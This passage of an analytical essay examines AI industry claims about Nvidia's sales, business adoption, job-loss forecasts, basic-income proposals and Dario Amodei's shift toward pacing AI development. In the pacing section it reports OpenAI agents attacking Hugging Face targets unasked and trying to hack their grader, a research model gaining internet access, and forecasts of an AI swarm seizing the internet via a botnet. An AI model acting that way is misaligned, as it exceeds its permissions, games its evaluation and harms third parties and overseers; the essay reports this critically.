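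Kress acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing". She answered that the labs' technology and customers were real, that independent lenders judged each neocloud deal on its merits, and that Nvidia could move the chips to other customers if one failed. The last point holds if a single lab gets into trouble, but it is much less reassuring if demand falls everywhere at once, because the other customers would then have spare chips too.

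She also said that the labs whose purchases Nvidia expects to support would account for roughly a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. Circular financing therefore can't explain most of Nvidia's sales, but it does weaken one kind of evidence for the claim that everybody is buying, because some buyers can afford their purchases only with Nvidia's help.

Fortune (2026) described another of Kress's arguments as a "data-driven rebuttal" to talk of an AI bubble. She said that about half of Nvidia's data centre business would come from customers other than the hyperscalers, so the company doesn't depend on a few giants. But on the same call she said this half was growing partly because hyperscalers were renting extra capacity from neoclouds, so some of the apparently independent demand comes indirectly from those same giants.

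Nvidia needs customers to keep buying because it has promised to pay its suppliers. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so the products it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion to make. The commitments equal more than three years of production at that rate, and Nvidia will use them up sooner only if sales keep growing quickly.

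Kress said in August that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, and by November the company expected revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in the next fiscal year, as Kerravala reports. Kress expected the five largest cloud companies to spend nearly $800 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. They can't earn that back from each other, so ordinary firms and their customers will eventually have to pay for it. This gives the sellers a strong reason to tell those firms that they have no choice but to adopt AI.

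### What adopters have gained so far

Official surveys show AI spreading quickly from a low base. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. At that pace most would use it within several years, as the sellers predict. But three years after ChatGPT's launch, four in five were still operating without it. This counts against the idea that waiting a year will put a firm out of business. Firms may still not be able to do without AI indefinitely, since the models of 2026 are far more capable and a firm can lose ground for years before it closes.

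Software development is a favourable test for the sellers because AI is unusually good at it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that AI can produce much more work of acceptable quality, although developers under orders to double the number of changes can also split one change into two.

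Demirer, Musolff and Yang traced AI's effect from writing code to what users receive. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), and downloads did not rise to match. Faster coding doesn't remove the work of deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it.

A 30 per cent rise in releases is still substantial, and a firm that achieves it while its rivals don't could take users from them. If the rivals do the same, they all release more software, but demand grows by less than the supply. That looks rather like the second version of the invented example, in which adopting is the right choice for each firm but most of the benefit disappears once they all adopt. The study can't settle this, since downloads don't measure profit, and a company may also use AI to produce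 the same software with fewer people.

The evidence for adopting early is better in manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data to study factories that had adopted AI. Productivity fell at first as the firms adjusted, then recovered, and early adopters grew more strongly over time. Firms that start late may go through the same drop in productivity after their competitors have recovered. However, most of the data predate the current chatbots, and firms that adopt a technology early are often better managed to begin with.

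Kress gave examples from Nvidia's customers. Samsung Electronics used Nvidia's software to speed up the computing behind one step in chip manufacturing by up to twenty times. Nearly 20 companies that build their products around AI now each have annualized sales of more than $1 billion, up from 13 at the end of 2025. These results are impressive, but a supplier naturally tells investors about customers that did well. The sales of companies founded to sell AI are also weak evidence that other businesses, such as furniture makers, need it.

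Nvidia's figures also give firms a reason to wait. Kress said that Vera Rubin produces tokens at one thirty-fifth of the cost of the previous generation. If that holds for a firm's own work, a job that costs $35,000 on the older machines will cost $1,000 on the new ones. A firm that bought hardware a year too early would be left with the higher running costs, while a firm that rents could switch. Starting early also helps the renting firm learn which tasks AI does well. So the evidence supports trying AI soon much better than it supports Huang's statement that everybody has to build infrastructure.

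Hoque, who distinguished weak from strong inevitability, writes in Fast Company Middle East that claims about how fast AI will spread through the economy "run through procurement departments, IT budgets, and board approvals". He adds that a company which deploys AI by default, on the vendor's schedule, is choosing one version of the future. A single board has less freedom than this implies if all its competitors are buying AI. But before it signs, it can ask what the system would earn if no competitor had one, and a trial in one department will often give a fair estimate.

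## Forecasts of job loss and proposals for a basic income

Huang told workers that they could protect their jobs by learning to use AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei expect AI to do much of the work by itself, and each has also proposed ways to support the people AI replaces. The best-known proposal is a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. If job loss is certain, the public can only decide how to compensate people and has no reason to debate whether employers should automate less or more slowly.

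### Altman's plan from 2021

Altman (2021) combined the forecast and the proposal most directly in "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay posted that March. He called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero. He said power would move from workers to the owners of capital, and most people would be worse off unless policy changed. He expected people to find new jobs, but thought many of those jobs would create little economic value. He proposed taxing companies and land because he thought income taxes would do even less to reduce inequality than they do now.

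Large companies would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year by issuing new shares. Landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash. An American Equity Fund would share out the proceeds among all citizens over 18. Altman estimated the payment ten years ahead:

1. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double, to $160 trillion in all.
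2. He assumed that the taxes would reduce these values by 15 per cent, to $136 trillion.
3. A 2.5 per cent tax on $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion a year.
4. Shared among 250 million adults, that is $13,600 each, or "about $13,500" in the essay.

About $8,500 of this would come in shares and $5,100 in cash. After ten years, the new shares would make up about 22 per cent of each large company, so the public would gradually gain ownership as well as income.

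The $13,500 figure depends on values doubling. At 2021 values, the same taxes would have funded about $6,800. Altman also wanted the full rate to apply only once the economy had grown by 50 per cent, which had last taken 13 years, at about 3.2 per cent a year. For the payment to reach $13,500 within ten years, annual growth would have to be about 4.1 per cent. Altman expected AI to make growth "extremely rapid".

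Even $13,500 is far less than most salaries. Altman thought the money would go further because AI would make goods cheaper. That is plausible for anything whose price is mostly labour costs, but he also expected land to double in value, so a tenant might pay less for food and legal advice but much more in rent.

Altman based the word "unstoppable" mainly on the trend in AI's abilities and on machines helping to build better machines. His nearest-term forecast was that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and by 2026 chatbots did both. But knowing what AI can do isn't enough to predict what employers and legislators will do with it. He also proposed a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rates, to stop people from "consistently voting themselves more money". Voters would then have only a limited say over the compensation for automation they had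 no say in.

### Shares, funds and federal cheques

Altman now prefers ownership to a basic income. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, quotes him telling the podcaster Theo Von that he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". His 2021 plan already paid more in shares than in cash, so the change is smaller than it sounds. One advantage of shares is that a legislature can cut a yearly payment more easily than it can take back property.

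In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. It also wanted firms to retrain workers and try a four-day week without a pay cut, Fortune (2026) reported. Unlike the fund, which would compensate people, these two measures affect how many keep their jobs. A second Fortune article (2026) compared the paper's logic to that of the investor Vinod Khosla, who says AI could automate 80 per cent of current jobs by 2030.

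AI companies would start the fund by donating shares. Fortune (2026) reported that industry sources expected a stake of 1 to 5 per cent. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May, so a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $170 for each of 250 million adults. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4 per cent of their value a year, each adult would get about $7 a year. Altman's 2021 tax would have collected the same stake in about two years and then continued. A rival bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would make the contribution compulsory and set it at 50 per cent. Even half of OpenAI would be worth only about $1,700 per adult, so a fund that could replace wages would need large stakes in many companies, or far higher share prices.

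In April 2026 Musk posted that the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI was a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid in cheques from the federal government. Colliander (2026) reports in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* that economists harshly criticised the idea. Mullick (2026) reports in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* that in June Musk proposed direct payments from the Treasury and argued that AI and robots would raise output enough to prevent inflation.

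His reasoning about inflation is sound if output rises as much as spending does. If the cheques raised total spending by 30 per cent and output also rose by 30 per cent, prices could stay the same, but if output rose by only 10 per cent, prices would go up by about 18 per cent. The cheques would therefore have to wait until robots had raised output enough to match the extra spending. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American prices were still rising by 3.7 per cent a year in late 2026.

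Musk said at the White House on 29 September that abundance and universal high income were the most likely outcome, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*. Gulf News reports that he also argued at the event that AI would transform jobs rather than destroy them and would increase demand for human labour. If he is right about jobs, there will be much less need for the cheques he proposed in April.

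### Amodei's forecast and his remedies

In May 2025, Amodei made the best-known forecast of job loss, saying that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He repeated it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, with a range of one to five years, or mid-2026 to mid-2030. He wrote "could" and agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, so his statement is a warning rather than an inevitability claim. Later in the essay, though, he wrote that "in the end AI will be able to do everything", without a hedge or a date.

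He began by explaining why earlier machines didn't cause lasting unemployment. When a machine does 90 per cent of a job, each worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent. As with Huang's advice to workers, this protects everyone's job only if customers want that much more output. When they don't, some people have to find other work, as farm workers did in factories and later in offices.

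Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat, for four reasons. AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did. It covers most kinds of mental work at once, so a junior lawyer can't escape by moving to finance. AI may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. It has tended to overtake less able workers first, and retraining may not help them. Developers also find its remaining weaknesses and train them away, often within months, whereas people spent decades loading raw material into machines that couldn't load it themselves.

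The breadth of AI is the strongest of these reasons. The usual reply, which Andreessen relies on, is comparative advantage. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with a person could cancel the gain from hiring one. A firm won't hire someone to save $5 of computing if writing the contract costs $50. This answer depends on AI being cheap and plentiful. While chips are scarce, firms have a reason to save them for the work that people do worst.

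The remedies Amodei suggested in January included better data on job loss, company efforts to reassign staff, philanthropy and progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies. He thought that rich companies might one day keep paying employees who no longer produced anything of economic value. In his June essay, he added wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would support a basic income paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Anthropic published a policy framework on job displacement at the same time.

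In January Amodei also suggested that AI companies might be able to steer their customers from "cost savings", where a firm does the same work with fewer people, towards "innovation", where it does more with the same number. He thought the market would produce both, and that any competitive AI company would have to sell some of each. By June he was writing that Anthropic always steered customers towards innovation as much as it could.

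If AI companies can steer their customers, the companies forecasting job losses partly control how many jobs are lost. Outsiders can't easily tell how hard Anthropic tries to steer its customers. Its Economic Index already records whether people use its Claude models to automate a task or to collaborate on it. The company could also publish how many of its large customers cut staff after adopting Claude.

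### What people can still change

Forecasts of mass unemployment usually run three claims together:

1. AI will be able to do most of the work that people do.
2. Employers will use it to replace people.
3. Wages will fall, and people will be poorer.

AI's rapid progress in 2026 makes the claim that AI will be able to do people's jobs the hardest to dispute, at least for work on a computer. That claim still depends on companies continuing to develop AI, which a binding limit could prevent.

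Whether employers replace people depends on relative costs, which the law can change. If a worker costs $60,000 a year and AI could do the same job for $50,000, a $15,000 tax credit for keeping the worker would cut the worker's cost to $45,000. If the price of the AI then fell to $5,000, the credit would have to exceed $55,000. Retention incentives can therefore delay replacement but probably not prevent it if AI keeps getting cheaper, which fits Amodei's description of his remedies as "ways to buy time". Rules that require a human doctor or judge would last longer because they don't depend on price. Employers' plans also matter, since a growing firm can use AI to serve more customers. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to create more jobs than it destroys if people mainly use it to invent things.

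Falling wages needn't make people poorer if they have other income. Someone whose pay drops from $50,000 to $30,000 but who receives $25,000 in dividends is better off. Altman's plan builds on this good idea, but it works only if legislators transfer ownership before workers lose their bargaining power. Amodei worries that democracy depends on the economy needing most of the population, and that citizens without that leverage would be easier to ignore. If nobody needed to employ them, their payments would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the money.

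### The OpenResearch cash study

Altman also helped fund the largest basic income study in the United States up to that time, according to Quartz. The 19th (2024) reports that he founded OpenResearch, the nonprofit that organised the study. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

Two nonprofits gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month, mainly to keep them in the study. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so later differences between the groups were very probably due to the extra money. Participants lived in Texas or Illinois, were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900. The larger payment raised household income by around 40 per cent.

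People who received $1,000 worked slightly less than the control group. The share working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower, and participants worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, individual income was about $1,800 a year lower. For each extra dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less. Payments to the two groups differed by $11,400 a year, so a typical household earned about $3,300 less and ended up about $8,100 better off.

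Participants spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, with smaller increases in spending on durable goods and education. They used the time they gained mostly for leisure. Quartz reported that the money gave people more freedom to look for jobs they wanted, but Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in participants' jobs and could rule out even a small one. Participants reported greater well-being in the first year but not afterwards.

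Other pilots suggest smaller effects on work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, reviews 122 American pilots. In the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Only four of those 30 gave money to at least 500 people, so most individual results are very uncertain.

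The OpenResearch study is good evidence about a temporary supplement for poor people who can find work, but it can't show what would happen if everyone received a payment after mass automation. The study tested whether people who can get jobs choose to work less, whereas after mass automation the main problem would be that employers didn't want them. An extra $12,000 a year would also affect a family with wages very differently from one that had lost them.

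A payment to everyone would also have effects that a small study can't produce. The $1,000 payments cost $12 million a year, too little to affect rents or wages in Texas, and nobody's taxes went up to fund them. Paying 250 million adults the same amount would cost $3 trillion a year and could change national prices, taxes and wages. Participants also knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. The study left out some of the people who would depend most on such a payment. According to the Administration for Children and Families, a US government agency, it excluded households where anyone received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing.

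### The labour figures for 2026

American unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). About 900,000 fewer people were unemployed, but Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million, so the number of people with jobs hardly changed. Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs in November, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). An economist quoted by Carbonaro attributes the weak labour supply to ageing and immigration, and the totals don't show what part AI played.

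The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is among young people in jobs where it can do many of the tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, November 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. The August 2026 revision, which uses payroll data on millions of workers up to June, puts the gap at 19 per cent.

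They found no similar gap for experienced workers and no widespread job loss across the economy. They don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and it is weaker in national surveys.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and less from dismissals. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) likewise finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people take longer to find work. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more steeply in exposed jobs, but found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

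Studies that count lost jobs can therefore miss much of the effect. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. A count of lost jobs leaves out graduates who were never hired. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), is the kind of measurement Amodei asks governments for, but it has the same weakness because it relies on unemployment insurance claims, which people looking for their first job usually can't make.

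Other researchers find no effect on employment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. In October, Yale's Budget Lab found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The evidence on pay is mixed. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, reports slower wage growth in jobs exposed to AI, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted hiring but not base pay.

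Far fewer than half of entry-level white-collar jobs had disappeared by mid-2026, the early end of Amodei's range. The 19 per cent gap fits the direction of his forecast, but it covers only one age group in exposed jobs, and part of it may have other causes. The forecast runs until 2030, and employment figures so far are weak evidence against it because employers have had only months to use the most capable models. The figures are stronger evidence against the claim that mass job loss has already begun.

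### Who gains from the forecasts

A forecast of job loss also advertises the product. A company that says its software could replace half of a bank's junior analysts is telling the bank how much it could save and investors how large the market might be. The promise of a basic income can make people less likely to oppose automation, which helps every company that sells it.

Altman also has an interest in World, formerly Worldcoin, which he co-founded. It scans people's irises to check that each account belongs to a different person, and it gives users a cryptocurrency. At its launch in 2023, its founders said it might eventually show how to provide a basic income funded by AI. A government that paid every adult would need to stop people from collecting twice. World could sell it a way to do so, though the United States could probably use tax and social security records instead.

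A company that expected its product to put millions of people out of work would deserve more criticism for keeping quiet than for saying so. Amodei says he warns about job loss to give governments and businesses the best chance to adapt. The warning also hurts Anthropic, since it makes the public more hostile to AI and gives legislators a reason to tax it. Anthropic's researchers have reported only tentative evidence of slower hiring of young people, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). A company that only wanted to exaggerate its product's power would be unlikely to publish such a cautious finding.

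The proposals differ in how much they would cost the people who make them. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and he accepts taxes aimed at companies like his. Under Altman's 2021 plan, OpenAI would owe about $21 billion in shares every year at its May 2026 valuation, though it could postpone payment for a time while it stayed private. A single donation of 1 per cent would cost it $8.5 billion. Musk's cheques would come from the Treasury, and his own AI business would pay nothing extra unless Congress also raised taxes on AI companies.

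## Dario Amodei: from calling a slowdown untenable to asking for one

In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". In another essay, published on 12 September, he wrote in bold type that "we must slow the pace". By then his company, Anthropic, was one of the leading AI developers, so his change of position could affect how fast AI advances as well as what people believe about it.

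### The January argument

Amodei gave three reasons for the January claim. He wrote that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple", so such systems almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computing power. If one company doesn't build them, others will do so "nearly as fast". And if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the prize is enormous and nobody could enforce a deal.

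Between them, these grounds cover all four premises of the replacement argument, which Altman's email of 2015 had hardly supported.

Amodei also wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably when people first learned to control fire. This is the most sweeping claim in the passage, but it supports his case the least because it includes no date. It would be just as true if powerful AI arrived in 1990 or in 2090, so it doesn't address whether people can delay it.

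The simple formula doesn't settle that question either, because carrying it out takes huge numbers of chips, which governments can restrict. Amodei's own exception to his claim relied on this. Democracies could slow authoritarian states down for a few years by denying them chips and the equipment for making them. He thought a longer delay was impossible because those states would eventually build their own. Democracies could "spend" this buffer on developing AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead, with a common legal framework governing the race between their own companies. He called the result a "slight moderation" in AI development.

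Amodei concedes a lot with this exception, since a legal framework that bound every company in the democracies would remove the problem of rival firms there. Authoritarian states would still be competitors, but chip controls would hold them back for a few years. In the same essay, Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. By that forecast, even a two-year delay would be substantial.

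Amodei also overlooked that the belief that nobody can slow down may be self-fulfilling, since the labs that hold it are one another's rivals. He made a similar point about pessimists, calling their belief that doom is inevitable false and "self-fulfilling".

In his January essay, Amodei asked for chip controls and fairly light rules. But he thought there was a "decent chance" that much stronger action would one day be justified, if people found better evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

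### From June to September

When Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement in June, it still saw little use in a pause by one lab. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats the company's explanation that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described the problem as the lack of a brake pedal. His description differs from Amodei's claim in January that a slowdown was untenable, because it implies that people could still build a way to slow down.

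The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 28 July described the same problem. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. By the next day, 1,224 people had signed it, including Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

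A count from the first evening found 546 signatories at Anthropic, or 9.8 per cent of its staff, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind lab. The total therefore reflects opinion at Anthropic more than opinion across the industry. OpenAI's smaller group is still important because it included the company's chief scientist and its chief research officer, who could have made a slowdown there very difficult.

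Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement far too mild. He said some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at more than 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, it would close immediately. The comparison conveys the urgency well, but a bridge has an owner who can close it, and the signatories were saying that nobody can yet do the same with AI.

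Pressure grew in early September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the main legislators behind three state AI safety laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. A few days later, Anthropic employees warned that AI's current course could lead to human extinction, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*.

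### Three steps and two reasons

In the September essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing requires companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
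2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would also help verify the second, because they could see a training run begin inside the company, while outsiders see a model only when the company releases it. The second step also has a legal problem, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for reasons like this.

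Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike the sentence about the transistor, this forecast has a date, so people will know by September 2027 whether AI has become that capable.

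### Which premise changed

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown when people proposed one in 2023. He wrote that it "made little sense" then because nobody could have used the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive, cheat or hack, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do all these things, and researchers can learn from them. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

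That may well be a good reason for having opposed a pause in 2023, but in January 2026 he gave a different one, that a substantial slowdown couldn't be done. He already thought then that extra time would be useful, since he wanted democracies to use their buffer to gain it. The two essays compare as follows.

| | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Can people slow AI down?** | Only slightly, with the help of chip controls | Yes, in three steps, some of them much harder than others |
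| **Would the extra time help?** | Yes, developers could take more care | Yes, because current models show what can go wrong |
| **How dangerous is the present pace?** | Serious, but without the evidence to justify drastic action | Possibly catastrophic within 6 to 12 months |

Amodei's view of the danger changed most. Greater danger is a reason to want a slowdown, but it can make one possible only if the obstacle was a lack of will, which seems to have been largely true for the American labs. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He then told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." So by September Amodei had evidence, which he had lacked in January, that his closest competitor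 might agree to a slowdown. But if one accident could change what was feasible within weeks, the earlier impossibility did not follow from the invention of the transistor.

A slowdown of American companies alone may never have been as hard as Amodei said. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in a blog passage quoted by a reader that the US government could already, with almost no preparation, require American companies to pace their development. That doesn't mean Congress or the president would want to.

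His argument about authoritarian states has, if anything, become stronger since January. The Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download and modify, reached frontier-level performance in the summer, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). By November Amodei was writing that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. That is hard to reconcile with his claim in September that pacing could gain a year or two without the United States losing its lead. If American labs started nine months ahead and a slowdown delayed them by 18 months, they would end up nine months behind, assuming Chinese labs kept their old pace. The more Chinese labs learn from American models, the smaller the loss would be, but Amodei would still need China's agreement, tighter chip controls or both, and he has asked for both.

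Puel is only partly right to call the September essay a reversal. A slowdown of a year or two fits within the buffer of a few years that Amodei allowed for in January, and it depends on the same chip controls. The new elements are Anthropic's willingness to go first with some measures and the attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, which Amodei could not see how to persuade in January.

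In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", but he no longer ruled out substantial slowing, which he had called untenable in January. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". In his view, therefore, Anthropic could stop by itself, but getting everyone else to stop is infeasible.

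### The replies

Altman agreed within hours. He said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks and promised evaluators the same access, according to Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*. Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Zuckerberg and Huang replied that companies can act alone, and the investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, told the labs to go ahead. Parekh adds that "Washington called it a hoax".

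The reply that companies can act alone applies well to only one of Amodei's two concerns. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so better containment at OpenAI could have prevented the attack whatever other labs did. The reply works poorly for his worry about AI that speeds up its own development, because one company's holding back doesn't stop its competitors from going ahead. Zuckerberg had recognised this in August, when he wrote that a lab that keeps its AI from improving itself will fall behind.

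Karpf (2026), a critic from the other side, also rejected the idea that the industry is caught in a process it can't control. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't trust companies to supervise themselves. He asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who works beside its staff, with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

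This objection is strong against voluntary access, which a company can also withdraw, but weaker against the full proposal. Karpf writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, but in September Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies. In November he proposed a law under which the government or licensed testers could block both the training and the release of a model. Legislators would still have to decide who pays the evaluators and whether evaluators may later work for companies they have examined.

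### What the labs had done by December

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some of their work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It resumed once it had tightened its controls.

On 29 September, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his evaluators, and that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. On 3 December the White House said that six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. The six include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had declined to join the call for pacing. They could sign without contradicting themselves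 because having an auditor doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI.

Anthropic went further in November by postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improves.

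The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the company's shorter wait to competition and investor pressure.

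In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, and calculates that six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. The comparison still shows that almost all the delay Amodei wants would have to come from a law.

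Releases did not visibly slow down in the autumn. On 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But releases are a late and unreliable sign of a slowdown. A model that appears in November was trained earlier, so Anthropic's delay would show up only in 2027, and a company can hold back a finished model while building better ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. By that definition, a slowdown needs a stated level and a date, and none of the measures taken by December includes them. Amodei's proposed law comes closer, because it would block models above certain thresholds unless their safety had improved to match.

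### What Anthropic stands to gain

In the essay that made his January argument, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's value had grown more than sixfold in a year. The company filed a draft for its stock market listing in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and was preparing the listing when he called for a slower pace. Karpf writes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

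On 30 November, after Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, to $98.85, Parekh reports. The offer price had been $83. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. Caution may even help Anthropic sell its models, since banks and hospitals want a supplier they can trust.

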